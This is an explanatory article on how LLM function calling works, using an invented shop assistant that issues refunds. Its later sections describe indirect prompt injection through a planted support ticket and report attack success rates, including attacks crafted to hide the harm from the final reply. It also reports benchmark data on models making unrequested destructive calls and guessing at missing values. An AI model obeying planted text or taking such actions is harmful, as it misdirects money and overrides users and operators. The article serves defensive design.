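# Function calling in LLM applications: how models propose actions and where the checks fail

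## How a model asks an application to act

Function calling, which many developers call tool calling, lets a large language model request work from other software, such as looking up a record, searching the web, sending a message, or moving money. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. With function calling, some of the text it produces follows a fixed, machine-readable format, and the program around the model treats that text as a request to run specific code with specific inputs. Typical uses listed by the security researcher David Mellafe Zuvic (2026) in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* are support agents that read email and refund payments, sales agents that update customer records, and workflow agents that operate a company's infrastructure.

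A *tool*, or function, is a piece of an application's code that the model may ask the application to run. A *tool definition* describes the tool to the model. It gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a *schema*, which is a machine-readable specification of the input fields and their types. A *tool call* is the model's request to run a tool, and it contains the tool's name and a value for each input (the *arguments*). The *executor* is the code that carries out the call. The *tool result* is what the executor returns, and the application adds it to the text that the model reads next. Some tools only fetch information. Others have *side effects*, which are changes outside the conversation, such as a payment or a sent email.

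In an invented example, an online shop's support assistant has three tools: `get_order(order_id)`, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` and `send_email(to, body)`. A customer, Ana, has signed in. She owns order A-17, worth 40 euros. Order B-52, worth 900 euros, belongs to someone else. Ana first asks for the status of order A-17.

### The five steps

OpenAI's current developer guide divides the exchange that follows into five steps. In the first, the application sends the model Ana's message together with the definitions of the tools it could call. In OpenAI's format, a definition of `get_order` would look like this:

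```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The last field turns on strict mode, which makes the model's calls follow the schema. The model reads the other fields as text. OpenAI's software inserts the definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, using a syntax the model was trained on. OpenAI bills developers for this text as input. The code behind the tool stays with the application. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude receives only the schema and, later, the result. So the shop's model cannot see whether `get_order` checks who owns an order before returning it.

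In the second step the application receives a tool call from the model:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A-17\"}"
}
```

When a model outputs a function call, the application has not yet looked anything up. The call is text containing a function name and an argument, and the argument is itself text that the application must parse before using it. A response may contain no calls, one or several, so each call has its own identifier.

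The third step belongs to the application, which runs its own code with the arguments from the call. In the fourth it makes a second request to the model, now including the result under the same identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "{\"order_id\": \"A-17\", \"total_eur\": 40, \"status\": \"shipped\"}"
}
```

The output can be JSON, an error code or plain prose, and the model will interpret the string as best it can. In the fifth step, the model produces either a final answer, here a sentence telling Ana that her order is on its way, or more tool calls, in which case the application repeats the cycle. Anthropic describes the same pattern as a loop that continues as long as the model gives tool use as its reason for stopping.

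None of the five steps has the application decide whether to run the call. OpenAI tells developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result". The guide's main worked example confirms that the model has produced a function call, matches the name, parses the arguments and runs the function. It needs no further check because the function returns a made-up horoscope. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* gives the same sequence, in which the application "then executes this tool" and feeds the result back. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* is more careful between the second and third steps. The application parses the arguments, validates them and decides "whether the call should actually run", and students learn that this separation is one of the main safeguards in such systems.

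The two accounts describe the same protocol, which permits either reading. An application can refuse a call by returning a refusal as the tool result, since the result may be any string, and the conversation will continue. But the developer has to write that refusal. An application that implements the five steps exactly as listed will run whatever call appears in the model's text.

### Whose computer runs the tool

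In the shop, the executor is the shop's own code. Anthropic reports that in the vast majority of tool traffic on its platform, developers likewise write the schema, run the code and return the result. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands or editing files, Anthropic supplies a schema on which it has trained the model, but the developer's application still runs the operation.

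Model providers also host some tools. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers. OpenAI offers web search, search over uploaded files and shell commands in hosted containers. It also supports connections to third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The developer enables a hosted tool in the request, and the provider's servers run the loop of tool calls and results, perhaps several times, before returning a response.

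In both arrangements, the model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. When the shop's code executes the call, the shop can run any check it likes before the call takes effect. When the provider executes it, the application usually learns of the call only after it has been completed, so the developer's main control is the earlier choice to enable the tool. A hosted search cannot refund an order, but it can bring text from strangers into the conversation in which the model will later write a refund call.

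### From calculators to customer accounts

Researchers began attaching tools to language models to make up for the models' weaknesses. In *MRKL Systems*, a paper from AI21 Labs, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) wrote that models had no current information, could not access a company's private data and could not do arithmetic reliably. They proposed a Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language (MRKL) system, in which a small neural network called a router passes each request to the most suitable module. A module might be another language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database.

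After choosing the calculator, the system still had to extract exact inputs from a sentence. Karpas and colleagues trained their system on sums with single-digit numbers and found that it then handled additions of up to nine digits without error, whereas GPT-3, working without a calculator, managed about 26% of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones. But a system trained on numerals got only 16% of problems right when the numbers appeared as words. The researchers traced every error to the wrong operation or the wrong numbers being passed to the calculator. A refund function can fail in the same way, because it pays out whatever amount it receives on whatever order it receives.

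Later in 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop in which a model reasons in writing, takes an action, observes the result and reasons again. The researchers taught this pattern to Google's PaLM model with a few worked examples in the prompt. For question answering, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for written reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone (27.4% against 29.4%). The researchers sorted a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand and attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful and threw off the model's later reasoning. Even an unhelpful tool result can therefore strongly influence what a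 model does next, and this influence matters much more when somebody else has written the result.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, moved tool use from the prompt into training. They had a model with 6.7 billion parameters insert candidate calls into ordinary web text, ran all of those calls, and kept the ones that helped. Their test for helpfulness compared two losses, a loss being a measure of how badly the model predicts the words that come next. Write *L*⁺ for the loss when the model sees both the call and its result, and *L*⁻ for the loss when it sees no call at all or sees the call without the result, whichever is lower. A call survived if

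*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. They then trained the model further on the surviving examples. On one of three sets of factual statements with a missing final word, the resulting model beat the best comparable model without tools by 18.6 percentage points, and across the three sets it consulted its question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases.

The division of labour between model and software is also unusually clear in Toolformer. The model writes a call in the middle of a sentence, followed by an arrow to signal that a result should come next. Ordinary software detects the arrow, stops the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. All five tools (question answering, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar) only return information, so the researchers could run every call the model invented and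 lose nothing but computing time. This training method would be unworkable with a live `issue_refund`, because the model's trial calls could issue real refunds.

OpenAI made the technique available to ordinary developers on 13 June 2023. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a function was needed and respond with JSON matching the function's signature. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, Simon Willison called the feature "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" and explained that the developer's code executes the function. But the tools were now of a different kind. The announcement's first example turns a request to invite a colleague for coffee into a call to `send_email`, and another turns a question about sales into a database query.

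In the announcement, OpenAI warned that there were still open research questions about making tools and models work together safely. It pointed to a proof-of-concept exploit in which "untrusted data from a tool's output can instruct the model to perform unintended actions". It recommended that developers take information only from trusted tools and ask the user to confirm before the application does anything with consequences outside the conversation, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

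The main danger was therefore public on the day the feature came out, along with advice to developers that partly addressed it. Neither of the two protections, trusted tools and user confirmation, is complete. A trusted tool can return untrusted text. For example, `get_order` is the shop's own code, but an order may contain a delivery note that a customer typed. A confirmation step establishes what the user wants, so it offers little protection when the user asks for something that isn't theirs.

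### A refund on someone else's order

Suppose that later in Ana's conversation the model proposes `issue_refund("B-52", 900)`. The call is well formed, the tool and the order both exist, and the order cost 900 euros. Suppose also that `issue_refund` uses the shop's own account with a payment company, and that this account can refund any order the shop has taken.

The model could have arrived at this call in several ways. Ana may have typed the wrong number by mistake, or deliberately in the hope of getting someone else's money. The model may have mixed up two orders. Or the cause may be *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone changes what the model does by placing instructions in content it reads, such as a web page, an email or a delivery note. *Tools*, from the documentation of LLM, an open-source program for working with language models, describes the danger as a malicious third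 party supplying content that leads the model to act against the interests of the application's user.

The shop's code receives the same line of text in every case. Mellafe Zuvic bases a design rule on this: the control on a call should not depend on why the model produced it. The rule relies on a *trust boundary*, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and the receiving side has to check it. Mellafe Zuvic places the application's code and its tools inside the boundary and the model outside, as "an untrusted parser and planner". The model's output depends on everything in its input, and the shop did not write all of that. Under this view, each tool call crosses the boundary, so the application has to check it however reliable the model usually is.

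The shop should check authorisation there, which is separate from authentication. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a party access to certain information. Authorisation now also covers actions, and means deciding whether a party may do a particular thing. Ana's password authenticated her when she signed in, but it doesn't establish that she may have the money from order B-52. An application that allows the call because the user has logged in has confused authentication with authorisation.

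The shop's problem also has an older name, from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operators had let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the records.

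Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. It had therefore used the company's authority to carry out the user's request. Security engineers now call a program a *confused deputy* when someone with less authority leads it to misuse its own. The shop's assistant is in a similar position because it acts both for Ana, who has a claim on order A-17, and for the shop, whose payment account can reach every order. An order number comes from the conversation, much as the file name came from the compiler's user, and the refund is made with the shop's authority. If anything, the assistant is easier to confuse, because Hardy's compiler took its file name only from the user who ran it, while a language model may pick up an order number from any text it has read.

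Patching the compiler was awkward because a rule against naming files in the home directory would have blocked legitimate uses, while a rule protecting the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did add a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have had no token for it. OpenAI's guide includes a loosely related suggestion, intended to spare the model unnecessary work. If the application already has the order number, the developer should leave it out of the refund tool's parameters and supply it in code. The model then cannot enter B-52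 or any other order number.

Two older principles apply to the same call, both from *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first section of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. *Least privilege* means every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. An assistant that only reports on deliveries doesn't need `issue_refund`, and taking the tool away removes the danger. The shop wants its assistant to give refunds, though, so it needs a narrower privilege than "refund any order", such as refunding only the signed-in customer's own orders.

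The second principle is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the outcome of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. For the shop, this means checking each refund as it arrives, with its actual order number and amount, rather than only checking once at the start of the conversation.

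In Hardy's story, Tymshare's operating system did check the request to open the billing file, and approved it because the compiler had permission. Saltzer and Schroeder had seen that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, but Tymshare's system could not tell the user's purposes from the compiler's. Similarly, the payment company in the example will check the refund on B-52, see a valid request from the shop's account and pay the 900 euros. Only the shop knows that the request began in Ana's conversation, so the shop's own code has to check whether Ana may have the money.

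## How a call is written and what a schema guarantees

The model writes the refund call on order B-52 the same way it writes a sentence. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the provider's software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. That text includes the tool definitions and any tool results. Training has taught the model to mark the start of a call and to write the function name and arguments in a fixed notation. The provider's software parses this notation into the structured object that the application receives.

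Parsing can fail even when the model behaves normally, because models write calls in different notations. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that the parser registered for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model recovered no calls in a test of 200 simulated conversations. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing only the serving software raised one model's score on a function-calling benchmark from 0.00 to 0.96.

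### Constrained decoding

Training makes a well-formed call likely but not certain. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool whose `passengers` field should hold an integer. Claude might instead supply the string `"two"` or `"2"`, which would break the booking code.

*Constrained decoding* removes such errors while the model is writing. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules from which software can work out which tokens could still lead to a valid document. All other tokens get probability zero, and the software rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. Write *x* for the text so far, *p*(*t* | *x*) for the model's probability of token *t*, and *A*(*x*) for the set of allowed tokens. The new probability is

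*p*′(*t* | *x*) = *p*(*t* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*) if *t* is in *A*(*x*), and 0 otherwise,

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the model's probabilities for all tokens in *A*(*x*).

Suppose the shop's refund tool had a further field, `method`, with two allowed values, `card` and `voucher`, each a single token. Ana has asked for her money back in cash, and the model has reached this field:

| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint |
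|---|---|---|
| `cash` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `voucher` | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| `card` | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.08 | 0 |

The two allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.32, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.32. A voucher remains three times as likely as a card. Ana asked for neither, but the call will certainly parse, and the most likely result is a valid request for a voucher. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written `cash`, and the shop's code could have rejected it with an error.

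Rescaling also works on one token at a time. A token stays available as long as it can lead to a valid document, even if the model gives every such document a very low probability. The finished call can therefore be one that the model would almost never have written without the constraint.

### What the providers enforce

OpenAI's strict mode requires every object in the schema to forbid extra fields and every field to be required. To make a field optional, a developer has to let it take the value null. If a required text field doesn't allow null, a model that has begun a call has to write something there even when the information is missing.

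If the developer asks for strict mode and the schema breaks these rules, the API rejects the request. If the developer leaves the setting out, the Responses API tries to convert the schema and, if it can't, falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false` in its response. The Chat Completions API uses best effort by default. Fine-tuned models lose strict mode on any turn where they make several calls at once. JSON mode, a separate option, is weaker because, according to OpenAI's help page, it ensures valid JSON, apart from some edge cases, but doesn't make the output match a particular schema.

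OpenAI also offers custom tools, which take one free-form string instead of named fields. A tool that runs Python, for example, can receive the code directly. The string is unconstrained by default, but the developer can attach a grammar, written as a regular expression or in a version of Lark, a notation for describing syntax. OpenAI then constrains the model's sampling to match the grammar, which describes the whole string character by character, unlike a JSON schema, which describes fields and their types. OpenAI's example is a pattern for timestamps such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". The pattern requires a month, one or two digits for the day, a four-digit year and an hour, so it would also match an impossible date such as February 31st. OpenAI warns that overly complex grammars can lead a model to produce output that fits the rules but is "semantically wrong".

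Developers using Anthropic's API turn on strict mode separately for each tool. It guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the name belongs to an available tool. For an integer field, it guarantees only the type, so `passengers` in the booking example could be 3 instead of 2. Anthropic's page overstates the guarantee when it says that the example will always contain `passengers: 2` and that developers have "no need to validate and retry tool calls".

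Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists further limits. A request can contain at most 20 strict tools. Anthropic's strict schemas cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, so a refund schema cannot cap the amount or rule out a negative one. Output can also depart from the schema if Claude refuses the request, reaches the length limit partway through, or changes the capitalisation of a listed value. A response with a capitalisation error still ends normally, so there is no warning.

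In June 2026, Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* listed four modes. VALIDATED lets the model choose between a text reply and a call, and ensures that calls follow the schema. ANY also ensures this but forces a call every time, so the model can't ask a question. NONE forbids calls. AUTO lets the model choose between text and a call but doesn't guarantee that calls follow the schema. AUTO is the default when an application supplies only its own functions, and VALIDATED is the default when it also uses Google's built-in tools or structured outputs. With all three companies, then, a developer who has never checked the setting may be getting calls that aren't guaranteed to follow the schema.

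### Shape, correctness and permission

A call has the right *shape* if it parses and fits the schema. It is *correct* if it names the right tool and its values match what the user wants and what is true. It is *permitted* if this user is allowed to take that specific action. Strict mode guarantees the shape, but the application has to check the other two through its own validation and authorisation.

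In strict mode, the definition of `issue_refund` would have the same layout as that of `get_order`, with these parameters:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model's arguments for the disputed refund are `{"order_id": "B-52", "amount": 900}`. The call passes the schema check because both required fields are present, their types are correct (a string and a number), and there are no extra fields. A tighter schema would hardly help. A pattern requiring a letter, a hyphen and two digits would match both B-52 and A-17. The shop sends the same schema for every customer, and it contains no information about who has signed in.

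The three properties can come apart in either direction:

| Ana's request | Call | Right shape | Correct | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund A-17 in full | `issue_refund("A-17", 40)` | yes | yes | yes |
| Refund A-17 in full | `issue_refund("A-17", "forty")` | no | – | – |
| Refund A-17 in full | `issue_refund("A-17", 4)` | yes | no | yes |
| Refund B-52 in full | `issue_refund("B-52", 900)` | yes | yes | no |

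An ownership check will not detect that Ana got 4 euros instead of 40, and a more accurate model will carry out her request for B-52 more faithfully. *Control Under Compression* (2026), a study of how tool-using models handle shortened context, similarly counts as failures both a well-formed call with a wrong argument and a correct final answer reached through a forbidden side effect.

### Wrong calls with no attacker present

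*PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark built to diagnose correctness errors, distinguishes missing tool calls, wrong arguments and unnecessary calls. The best-known benchmarks mostly report a coarser measure, the share of whole tasks that a model completes.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with single requests. Its software parses the model's call and compares the function and arguments with a reference answer. Some requests need several independent calls, and one set of requests comes from real users (*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, 2026). By 2025 the leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and with decisions over many steps (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). The multi-turn results are therefore now more informative.

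That part has 800 conversations with a scripted user and simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and travel booking. After each turn, the checker runs the reference calls on a second copy of the services, compares its state with that of the copy the model used, and checks whether the model's results include those from the reference calls. The conversations fall into four categories of 200. Two of them, `base` and `long_context`, supply everything the model needs. In `miss_func`, a function the model needs is absent for one turn, and in `miss_param`, the user leaves out a needed value.

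Kovalenko and Redchych ran 13 models through it for their November 2026 paper. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 71.5% of the `base` conversations and 64.9% across all four categories, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 58.0% and 49.1%. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, beat both with 77.0% and 70.1%. The researchers had a $100 budget for commercial models, which ruled out Anthropic's larger ones. Not every failure involves a wrong call. The scripted user never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask before deleting a file fails the conversation.

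They therefore also counted *destructive* calls absent from the reference solution, meaning calls that delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. Over the 200 `base` conversations, where the model had all the information and nobody was trying to mislead it, Sonnet made 17 such calls, Haiku 24 and Llama-xLAM-2-8B 48. When the researchers failed every conversation containing an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated write, Sonnet dropped to 69.0% and Llama-xLAM-2-8B to 62.5%, which put Sonnet ahead instead of behind. The counts depend on how "destructive" is defined. Haiku's total over all 800 conversations is 70 by one annotator's definition and 201 by the final, broader one.

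Models made more unrequested destructive calls when the right tool was missing. In `miss_func`, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls and a smaller model from the same family made 129, often by using a destructive function in place of the absent one. Strict mode cannot prevent this, since the substitute is a real tool and the arguments fit its schema. It would catch calls to functions that do not exist. Kovalenko and Redchych found 464 of these in 4,388 logged conversations from six models.

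Liu and Han measured what models do when information is missing. BFCL contains some requests twice, once complete and once with a value or function removed. The model should make the call on the complete version, and hold back and ask on the incomplete one. Liu and Han found 223 such pairs in which the call would change something, and recorded whether each of seven models attempted a change. GPT-5.4 did so on 83.4% of the complete turns and 22.0% of the incomplete ones. The other six models did so on 33% to 48% of the incomplete turns. A few of the attempts on incomplete turns were harmless, such as a separate step that the user had already authorised. Liu and Han score each model by averaging how often it acts on complete requests with how often it holds back on incomplete ones. GPT-5.4 scores 80.7%, or 83.6% with credit for the harmless attempts. A model that always acts or never acts would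 score 50%.

BFCL's official score does not count the incomplete turn. Liu and Han showed the effect by adding one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act without asking. On `miss_param`, the share of turns in which the model tried to change something despite the missing value doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%, and its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. A developer who uses this score to pick a model or tune a prompt may end up with more guessing. In the shop, Ana could ask for a refund without saying which order, and the model could fill in an order number anyway.

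### Success once and success every time

The tau-bench family is closer to the shop's situation. A language model plays a customer, and the model under test has to help while following a written company policy, using tools that read and change a database. Software then checks whether the final database is correct. The original version has 165 tasks, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). *CAST* (2026) describes 115 tasks about a retailer with 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change data, and 50 about an airline. Its successor, tau2-bench, lets the simulated customer use tools too. The latest version, tau3-bench, adds banking and voice conversations, according to *SEATauBench* (2026).

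Scores vary widely by domain. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed the scores Aleph Alpha had reported for its Kolibri-1 model: 94.7% on telecoms tasks, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking. The banking tasks require a model to find the relevant rules in roughly 700 documents, and *FraudBench* (2026) notes that even strong reasoning models do poorly on them. OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline*, also in October 2026, ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 80.2%.

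Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the tests. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from BFCL, tau2-bench and two other benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict in 18.5% of cases. The disputed verdicts included both failures for models that had done the task and passes for models that hadn't, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of a model's calls are wrong.

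An average also hides whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. Tau-bench introduced a measure for this, *pass^k*, the probability that a model completes a task in all of *k* separate attempts. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. With three successes in four trials and *k* = 2, there are six possible pairs of trials, and three of them contain two successes, so the estimate is 0.5. The similar-looking *pass@k* asks for at least one success in *k* attempts, and so goes up with *k* while pass^k goes down.

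The chance of passing all *k* attempts at a task falls faster when failures are spread across every task than when they are confined to a few. A model with a 90% chance of success on every task passes eight attempts in a row about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If a model instead always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its score stays at 90% for any *k*. Developers can find and fix the second model's problem much more easily.

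Real models lie in between. *E-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark of multi-step tasks in software products, gave each model three attempts per task. Kimi-K3 came first with an average success rate of 73.79%. It solved 87.62% of the tasks at least once and 58.82% all three times. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have solved only about 40% all three times, so its failures do cluster on the harder tasks. But on about 29% of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For these tasks, one successful test run is weak evidence that the model will succeed the next time a customer asks.

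## Whose words can shape a call

When the model fills in the order number of a refund call, everything in the conversation so far can affect its choice. The provider's software joins the system instructions, the tool definitions, Ana's messages, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier calls into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins and whether it came from the system, the user or a tool, but they are tokens too, and the model has no separate input reserved for the shop's instructions.

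Developers train models to follow the system instructions and the user, and to give less weight to anything in a tool result that looks like an order. This training makes a model less likely to obey such orders, but the tool result is still part of its input, so a sentence on a web page can make a particular function name or argument more likely. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep directives apart from content, and lists indirect prompt injection as one of its consequences.

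Tool results have to influence calls, or tools would be of little use. If Ana asks for a refund on her latest order without giving its number, the model has to find the number in a tool result and copy it into the next call.

### A ticket that names another order

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `search_tickets(query)`, so that the assistant can see how staff handled similar problems in the past. Ana writes that order A-17 arrived damaged and asks for her money back. The model searches for tickets about damaged parcels, and one of the results is from the customer who placed order B-52. That customer has worded the ticket so that a model reading it will treat B-52 as the order to refund. When the model starts its next call, it has this text in front of it:

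| Text, in order | Written by | Order named |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions and tool definitions | the shop | none |
| Request for a refund | Ana | A-17 |
| Call to `search_tickets` | the model | none |
| Ticket found by the search | the customer behind B-52 | B-52 |

When the model fills in the `order_id` field of a call to `issue_refund`, either order number is a possible continuation. If the ticket has made B-52 more likely, the shop's code receives `issue_refund("B-52", 900)` in the middle of Ana's conversation. The search tool worked correctly, and the attacker used only the support form open to every customer, without breaking into an account or changing any software.

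Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker of this kind, who controls content but cannot change the application's code, tools or policy. The content could also be a product description or a message from another AI agent. Hostile tool definitions work similarly. The ticket also stays in the conversation after the next call, so it can affect a refund that Ana requests several messages later.

The planted text could be a false statement rather than a command, such as a ticket saying that B-52 is the replacement for Ana's damaged order. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, the company that develops the Beam model, tries to separate commands from information in its agent software. The software's standing instructions tell the model that tool results may supply values for the user's task, such as an ID, but not instructions about what to do next. A model could obey this rule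 and still copy the wrong order number, because the rule allows tool results to supply order numbers.

### How often models follow planted text

Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate depends on what they count as success and whether the attacker can adapt the text after seeing how the model responds.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, set a pattern that many later tests follow. It gives a model an ordinary task and simulated tools, plants an instruction in one of the tool results, and scores separately whether the model finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Reflection recently ran a version of this test on 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model faced the same planted message, written as if it came from the user, in 949 episodes, and the attacker did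 not adapt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never carried out the attacker's task, while Inkling 1T did so in 43.4% of episodes.

Reflection then added its standing instructions about tool results. Inkling's rate fell to 1.1%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 32.5% to 5.2%. On a second, newer set of tasks, GPT-OSS-120B still carried out the attack in 11.6% of episodes with the instructions in place. A low rate can also mean that a model gets little done. Nemotron 3 Ultra had a rate of 1.2% without the instructions, but it completed only 61% of the users' tasks even when nobody was attacking it. Reflection limits its conclusions to this one fixed attack.

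Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume traffic, attempted unauthorised calls at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. These figures count attempts rather than breaches, because the test software kept every call away from real systems. The group averages have no paired confidence interval, and they hide wide differences between models. GPT-4o mini attempted the call in every trial and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but some flagship models also had high rates.

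In a separate comparison, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that requested the same dangerous action in two ways, once crudely and once as a step needed to finish the user's task. With the second framing, GLM-4.7's compliance rate rose from 28% to 100% and Mistral Large's from 3% to 46%, but that of Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish. One author wrote all the texts, and the scenarios lasted a single turn. Still, a model that ignores an obviously out-of-place order may well follow a ticket's instruction about refunds when a customer has just asked for a refund.

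Attackers did adapt in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI laboratories and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could try a text, read the model's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. To succeed, they usually also had to keep the model's final reply from revealing what had happened.

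They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scenarios in which the model called tools had the highest rate, 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for operating a computer through its screen and 2.51% for coding. The researchers regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation. But the scoring also lowers the rates. An attack that caused the harm but failed to hide it usually counted as a failure, and so did any attempt that a participant never submitted.

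Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A shop therefore gains little by hiding which model it uses.

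The laboratories' own figures are newer but hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat tabulated what four companies publish. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how the attack success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for connections to outside services, using known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those arriving through tools and outside content, as the shop's ticket would, succeeded more often.

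Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports similar or better performance than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

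### What a low rate means over many attempts

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. If training cuts *p* to 0.05%, the chance over 1,000 attempts drops to 39%, so the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same odds. In the shop, *n* is the number of times the model reads a hostile text, which may be far smaller than the number of conversations.

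Independence means that the outcome of one attempt tells nothing about the next. Real attempts don't behave this way, as a different Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 makes clear. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates, which the table compares with the formula:

| Attempts | Formula, with *p* = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
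| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

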